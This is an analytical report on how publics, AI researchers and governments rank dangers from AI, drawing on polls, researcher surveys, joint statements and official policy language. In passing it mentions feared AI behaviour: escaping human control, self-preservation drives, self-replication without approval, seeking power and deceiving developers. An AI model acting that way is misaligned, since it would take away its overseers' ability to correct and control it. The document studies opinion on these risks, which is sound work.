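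When the students judged which of several threats was most likely to cause human extinction, misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours, came last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. But among their concerns about AI, existential risk came third, behind surveillance and misinformation and ahead of inequality, political tension and bias. The suffering of artificial beings came last, as AI suffering did in Clearer Thinking's survey.

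Chinese students thought other threats were more likely than AI to wipe out humanity, but existential risk was still one of their main worries about AI.

Surveillance was the top concern, even though political caution may have kept some students from naming it. It is also the listed concern closest to subjugation, though a student who worries about cameras in a lecture hall isn't necessarily thinking of permanent tyranny. We also can't infer much about the rest of the country from students at two elite universities, since many of them may go on to work in AI or government.

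### What people name without a list

Fewer people identify AI as a danger when asked an open question than when a poll mentions it. In Rethink Priorities' survey, far more British adults named nuclear war or climate change than AI among the three most likely causes of extinction. In the survey of 300 Americans described earlier, 24% named AI in response to a similar question, and the organisers counted them as aware of the risk. By comparison, 63% of Americans in the Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

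Opinion may have changed between the two American surveys, but people could also give both answers on the same day. Someone who considers AI a moderate risk might leave it out of their three answers because they consider nuclear war, climate change and pandemics greater risks. Others may never have connected AI with extinction until a pollster asked about it.

People's answers about what might cause human extinction are easy to change. The Existential Risk Observatory, the Dutch non-profit behind the survey of 300 Americans, has asked Dutch and American participants to list likely causes of extinction before and after seeing a news item about the danger from AI. More of them listed AI afterwards. This is useful to campaigners, but the participants had just seen the item, and they may also have guessed what the researchers wanted to hear. Asking them again six months later would show whether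 the change lasted.

People's answers to open questions about what might cause human extinction don't show how bad they think it would be, since those who name nuclear war and those who name AI are giving different causes of the same outcome.

### Do warnings of catastrophe displace other concerns?

Some critics fear that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. If they were right, a country's worries about AI would partly depend on which warnings its newspapers printed, and concern about one harm would fall as concern about another rose.

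In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe make people less concerned about immediate harms. They ran three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophic risks without reducing concern about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about the immediate harms throughout.

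This is good evidence that people don't have a fixed amount of worry to share out. However, people can easily say they are very concerned about two things. A parliament with one afternoon for AI, or a foundation with a million dollars, has to choose between them, and warnings of extinction could still affect that choice. Months of alarming news might also have a different effect from a few headlines. The experiments took place in two of the countries where people are most negative about AI, so they don't show how the same headlines would affect people in Nigeria or China.

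### Why job loss can come first

Job loss often does better than extinction in these polls, and it is tempting to conclude that people think it would be worse. But none of the questions measured badness:

| Poll | What people judged | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, June 2026 | Their top concerns for the next five years | Worry |
| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | The risk that AI will destroy humanity | Likelihood |
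| Pew Research Center, jobs | Whether AI will mean more jobs or fewer | Likelihood |
| Pew Research Center, mood | Whether they are more concerned or more excited | Worry, set against excitement |
| Gallup | Whether AI worries them and will help their country | Worry and expected benefit |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Whether a threat to human survival concerns them | Worry |

Worry combines how bad an outcome would be with how likely it seems. Suppose, as a simplification, that a person's worry about an outcome equals its badness multiplied by its probability. She will then worry more about job loss than about extinction if

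badness of extinction / badness of job loss < probability of job loss / probability of extinction

If she gives mass job losses a 70% chance and extinction a 5% chance, the right-hand side is 14, so she could think extinction 13 times as bad as mass unemployment and still rank unemployment first. If she gives extinction a 0.1% chance, she could think it almost 700 times as bad.

These numbers grow if she also worries less about outcomes that are further away. Suppose she expects the job losses in ten years and extinction, if it comes, in fifty, and her worry about an outcome halves for every ten years it is away. The extra forty years divide her worry about extinction by 16, so with the original probabilities she could think extinction more than 200 times as bad as unemployment and still worry about it less. Public First asked about the next five years, so her answer to that question would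 leave out extinction altogether.

Real people don't do this arithmetic, and many probably can't feel 200 times as worried about anything. Someone whose rent is due may also worry about her job because she can picture losing it and can do something about it, such as retraining.

By the same simple formula, if people worry more about one outcome than another, even though they consider it less likely and no nearer, they must think it worse. The students in Beijing may be an example. They were more concerned about existential risk from AI than about inequality, and most of them presumably thought that AI was much more likely to increase inequality than to end humanity. To check this, Corvino would have had to ask the students how likely they thought each outcome was.

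## What AI researchers and governments name as the gravest outcomes

Surveys of AI researchers can give seemingly contradictory results because their questions differ. In one survey, only 3% named a threat to human existence as their greatest worry about AI. In another, about half gave human extinction, or something comparable, at least a 10% chance. Scientists and governments have also signed joint statements about the dangers of AI, but these rarely say which outcome would be worst.

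### The 3% survey

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, and they think their survey is the largest of its kind so far. In the summer of 2024 they emailed 99,516 authors from an online archive of research papers. About 5% completed the English-only questionnaire, and the analysis covers 4,260 people. Those who named their country of work listed 92 countries, most often the United States (25%), Britain (11%) and China (8%).

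The researchers asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people write whatever they liked. They then read 3,718 answers and sorted them by hand into 51 categories, putting some answers in two or three. These are some of the results:

| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
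| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Lack of human oversight | 1.9% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, points out that a larger group worried about controlling future AI or aligning it with human values. This group was only slightly larger (4.0%). But several categories resemble loss of control, including the one for AI making important decisions with little human involvement. Together with existential risk, they account for at most 10.3% of answers, about the same as the biggest single category. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges that it involved subjective judgement. (The team divided worries about misuse finely too. Nearly a quarter of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.)

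The categories also mix causes with outcomes. "Malicious use" could easily include a researcher who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus that kills everyone, and "concentration of power" could easily include one who feared a permanent dictatorship. But not everyone in these categories had such extreme outcomes in mind. One person under "malicious use" wrote that they weren't worried about a rogue superintelligence at all, but about people using much stupider AI for their own benefit.

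About half of respondents (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey left undefined, is inevitable. They were more likely than the others to worry most about existential risk or alignment (around 5%, compared with 1%).

Among these researchers, 87% said the benefits of AI at least balance its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an official survey. But when researchers and the public chose from the same list of possible harms, both groups picked the same top three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

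### Three surveys that seem to disagree

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In one question, it asks for the probability of future AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The median answer in 2023 was 5%. In the latest survey, carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

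Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which are compatible because a person can think a danger is exaggerated and still want engineers to guard against it.

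The results look very different side by side:

| What respondents did | Result |
|---|---|
| Named the one thing that worried them most | 3% named existential risk |
| Estimated a probability | Median of 10% for extinction or similar disempowerment |
| Rated their concern about several scenarios separately | 46% were substantially or extremely concerned about powerful AI with badly set goals |
| Agreed or disagreed with a statement | 77% said AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |

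One person could give all of these answers. A researcher might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and be almost certain that deepfakes will disrupt elections. She would tell AI Impacts "10%", say she was extremely concerned about both dangers, and agree with Field's statement. If she could name only one thing, she might well write "misinformation".

The figures of 3% and 46% both measure worry, so the difference between likelihood and worry doesn't fully explain the conflict. People can be very concerned about every scenario when they rate each one separately, but they have to leave the rest out when they name only one. The order of concerns is fairly similar in the two surveys. In AI Impacts' survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would make it easier to spread false information and 77% about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, compared with 46% for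 AI with badly set goals.

A small poll suggests that researchers hold both views. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the online publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Most thought the major risks came from how people might use AI and how its spread might affect society. But 64% also found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

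O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts' approach treats researchers as if their expertise let them see the future, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Their doubt about researchers' foresight has some force, because forecasts can change by decades with the wording of the question. In the latest survey, the median date by which machines had an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098.

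But an open question that asks for a single worry can't show that the other 97% consider extinction unlikely or less bad than misinformation. Portfolio makes a similar point and adds that the two surveys used different samples.

AI Impacts' question is also hard to use for ranking outcomes because it combines two of them. A researcher who answers 10% might be thinking almost entirely of extinction, or almost entirely of a future in which people survive without power. The word "similarly" also implies that some kinds of disempowerment are about as bad as extinction, but whether that is true is one of the things a ranking should establish. Newspapers have often simplified the question further. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines from January 2024 that reported the earlier median as a 5% chance that AI could "wipe out humanity".

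The results also depend on who answers. When organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a slightly modified version of the question, the average answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among researchers in 2023. People who come to an event about AI and extinction are probably more worried than most. Researchers who answer a long survey may also be unusual, though *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found that most groups examined in 2023 responded at similar rates.

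### Why experts disagree

Field found that experts' beliefs tended to form two clusters. Those in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that humans can always switch them off, and that people overstate catastrophic risks. Those in the second see future AI as an agent that may escape control, and they tend to expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation.

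These are mostly disagreements about what AI will be like. An expert can belong to the first cluster without thinking extinction is acceptable. Field's survey therefore gives some support to the idea that experts disagree more about how likely outcomes are than about how bad they would be, although he didn't ask them how bad any outcome would be. His sample was also small, and most of its safety researchers came from the same fellowship programme.

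A larger study did ask about severity. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports on a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) project in which 272 experts from 37 countries considered 24 categories of risk. The project used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasoning and then revise their answers. They scored severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) and rated dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, competitive dynamics and false information as the most severe categories.

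When the experts named their top three concerns, no category got a majority. Weapons and cyberattacks led with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%.

These results come closer to a ranking by badness than most, but the top of the scale was too low to separate the worst outcomes. The study counted anything that killed more than a million people, or cost more than $100 billion, as a catastrophe. An expert could therefore give a 5 both to an event that killed a million people and to extinction, which would kill about 8,000 times as many. Most of the categories are also causes rather than outcomes. Competitive dynamics, for instance, might lead to a rushed and dangerous AI system or only to a few bankruptcies.

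Still, many of these experts seem to fear people who gain too much power through AI. AI Impacts likewise found that around 70% of its respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about authoritarian regimes using AI to control their populations, compared with 46% for AI with badly set goals. This doesn't show that they think subjugation by people would be worse than subjugation by AI, because many also consider it more likely.

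O'Donovan's team found no substantial differences between researchers in Britain and those elsewhere on any major issue, but they don't break down worries by country. A reliable breakdown would be hard to produce because some groups are small. About 300 respondents worked in China, and if 3.4% of them named existential risk, that would be ten people. Fewer than 300 worked in low- and middle-income countries other than China and India.

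AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, found a large regional difference in researchers' expectations about timing. Those who had studied in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in about 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it to take about 74.

### Five joint statements

The joint statements have a wider range of signatories than most surveys, but they are much vaguer about what each person thinks:

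| Statement | Who signed | Dangers it names | Does it rank them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on AI risk, May 2023 | Scientists and heads of AI companies | Extinction from AI, pandemics, nuclear war | Treats all three as global priorities |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the European Union | Catastrophic harm, misuse, problems of control, disinformation, bias | No |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, Beijing, March 2024 | Chinese and Western scientists, and some people from industry | Catastrophic or existential risks, and five dangerous kinds of AI behaviour or use | No |
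| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Former heads of state, Nobel laureates and others | Engineered pandemics, manipulation, mass unemployment, human rights abuses, loss of control | No |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Scientists, politicians, religious leaders and celebrities | Economic obsolescence, lost freedom and control, threats to national security, extinction | No, though it mentions extinction last, as the extreme case |

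The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* to make it easier for experts to speak openly about the most severe risks. The statement calls for the world to make preventing human extinction by AI a priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind all signed it.

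This statement compares the priority of different causes. Someone could sign it and still believe that a permanent dictatorship would be worse than extinction, because dictatorship isn't on the list. It also doesn't commit signatories to any particular action, so the heads of AI companies could sign it and go on building more powerful systems.

The Bletchley Declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models but doesn't mention extinction. The United States, China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia were among the governments that signed it at a summit in England. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, points out that the declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories. He adds that Chinese officials had long feared exclusion from international rule-making, so China had a reason to sign whether or not its leaders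 shared the declaration's concerns.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China and the West. At their Beijing meeting, participants proposed more precise limits. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) quotes one of them: "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". The others concern AI that seeks power, helps people build weapons of mass destruction, carries out serious cyberattacks or deceives its developers. The signatories included Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, and the head of Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese company.

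These limits would be much easier to enforce than a ban on extinction, but people could support them for different reasons. One signatory might fear that a self-copying AI will kill everyone, while another just doesn't want software that nobody can remove from the world's computers.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines goes further by asking governments to reach an agreement by a deadline, but it leaves the choice of red lines to them. Two governments could therefore welcome it with quite different prohibitions in mind.

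The most demanding of the five is the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would stay in place until there was broad scientific agreement that such AI could be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. Signatories included Yao, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. They are unlikely to agree about much else, which makes the statement a good example of people supporting the same measure for different reasons. (Rawls would want to know more before he called it an overlapping consensus, such as whether they would still support the ban after living with it for ten years.)

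The statements show that people from rival countries can sign the same words about catastrophic AI. This is an achievement, given how hard it is to get Washington and Beijing to sign anything together, but the signatories may still rank the outcomes differently. A Chinese scientist who thinks extinction would be by far the worst outcome and an American senator who thinks Chinese world rule would be worse could both sign all five statements without discovering that they disagree.

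Signatures also aren't evidence of the views of people who refused to sign or were never asked. A diplomat may represent 1.4 billion people and usually signs without polling them. Most of these texts require signatories to give up very little, so they are weaker evidence of what people think than a treaty that required signatories to give up something valuable.

### What governments say

Chinese leaders speak mainly about keeping control of AI. In 2021, an expert committee under the science ministry called for AI to remain "always under human control", and Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated the idea in October 2023. Also in 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people should always be able to press the stop button. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes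 Xi as telling a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, campaigns for international limits on superintelligence and chose these quotations to show that China would cooperate, so it had good reason to include the most alarming ones it could find. Yet none of the quotations from politicians or official documents mentions human extinction, while some from scientists do. Yi Zeng, who co-wrote the Chinese survey on Strong AI, has said that a superintelligence might see humans as humans see ants, and he told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause "the extinction of humankind" in both the short and the long term.

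Zeng's views aren't on the fringe in China. In an interview published by China Daily, *Superintelligence development* (2026), he says that minor differences between a superintelligence's goals and human values could have catastrophic consequences. He wants safety to come before capability, and argues that it is better to slow down than to end up in an "irreversible and perilous situation". The interviewer was a commentator from the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, so the party probably doesn't object to such warnings, though it hasn't necessarily adopted them.

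China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee first issued in September 2024, comes closer to the scientists' language. It lists the risk that AI could replicate itself, seek power and try to take control from humans, along with many more ordinary risks such as discrimination and leaks of personal data. A second version in 2025 made preventing loss of control one of its principles, but the framework doesn't single out this risk as the worst.

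Translation adds to the difficulty because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security. A document about AI *anquan* could therefore concern runaway machines, hackers or politically sensitive content. Sheehan thinks that when Chinese leaders used to call for "controllable" AI, they mostly meant that China should control its own technology. A statement about control can thus reflect a fear of losing control to machines, to foreigners, or to both.

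The US government's official language on AI has changed with the president. Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 listed evading human control among the dangers of very capable models, along with weapons and cyberattacks. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. In Paris the following month, Vice President JD Vance told other governments that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI.

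In September 2026, after Trump and Xi met, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a series of talks on AI. Washington called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios, while a Chinese statement reported by The Express Tribune used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments have agreed to talk about dangerous AI, but they haven't said which danger they consider the greatest.

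European officials have been more willing to mention extinction. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the 2023 extinction statement in her annual speech to the European Parliament that year. But European law's outright bans cover uses of AI such as social scoring and harmful manipulation. The law also requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce problems of control. The bans alone are a poor guide to what Europeans consider the worst outcomes, because a legislature can ban social scoring fairly easily, whereas nobody knows how to write a law that guarantees humanity's survival.

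Governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America tend to say more about who will benefit from AI. The African Union's 2024 strategy concentrates on development and discusses risks such as bias, job losses and damage to African cultures. A 2025 statement on AI by leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa, emphasised the needs of the Global South and fair access to the technology. A government whose citizens mostly lack good internet connections has an obvious reason to raise access first. It might still consider extinction far worse, but it has less influence over whether a foreign AI company causes it.

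Governments can find it even harder to agree on wording about inequality than on wording about catastrophe. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about sixty countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused, although both had signed the Bletchley Declaration fifteen months earlier.

### Does talk of existential risk serve particular interests?

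Dong compares American, European and Chinese descriptions of AI risk and argues that each suits the people who use it. American warnings of existential risk present American companies as both the source of the danger and the partners everyone needs in order to control it. The European emphasis on ethics builds on Europe's experience of regulating data, while China's talk of a public good challenges Western dominance. Dong thinks companies do the same, as when OpenAI stresses the alignment research it is good at.

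On this account, people first decide what kind of governance they want and then choose risks to justify it. This is possible because AI risk is so uncertain. Physicists can measure the blast from a nuclear weapon, but nobody can yet prove whether mass unemployment or a machine takeover is the greater danger.

Dong is probably right that interests affect which risks governments emphasise, but a claim can serve someone's interests and still be true. Small island states talk more about rising seas than landlocked countries do because the seas threaten to flood them. Dong accepts part of this point, writing that safeguards and technical research remain essential however people define the risks. Dong's argument also applies to China. If China presents safety as a public good to gain influence, a Chinese scholar's claim that existential risk is an American framing might serve the same purpose.

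Some of the evidence also doesn't fit the theory. Dong associates warnings of existential risk with American interests, but Yao and Zeng have issued such warnings in Beijing. They might gain funding or influence from them, as Dong suspects experts in general do, but they could presumably gain more by telling their government what it wants to hear. In 2025, the American government dismissed much of the talk about safety, even though the theory holds that such talk benefits American companies.

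Official language isn't a good guide to how people rank outcomes. A Chinese negotiator might be very worried about extinction in private but avoid the word because it sounds like an American argument for keeping advanced chips out of China.
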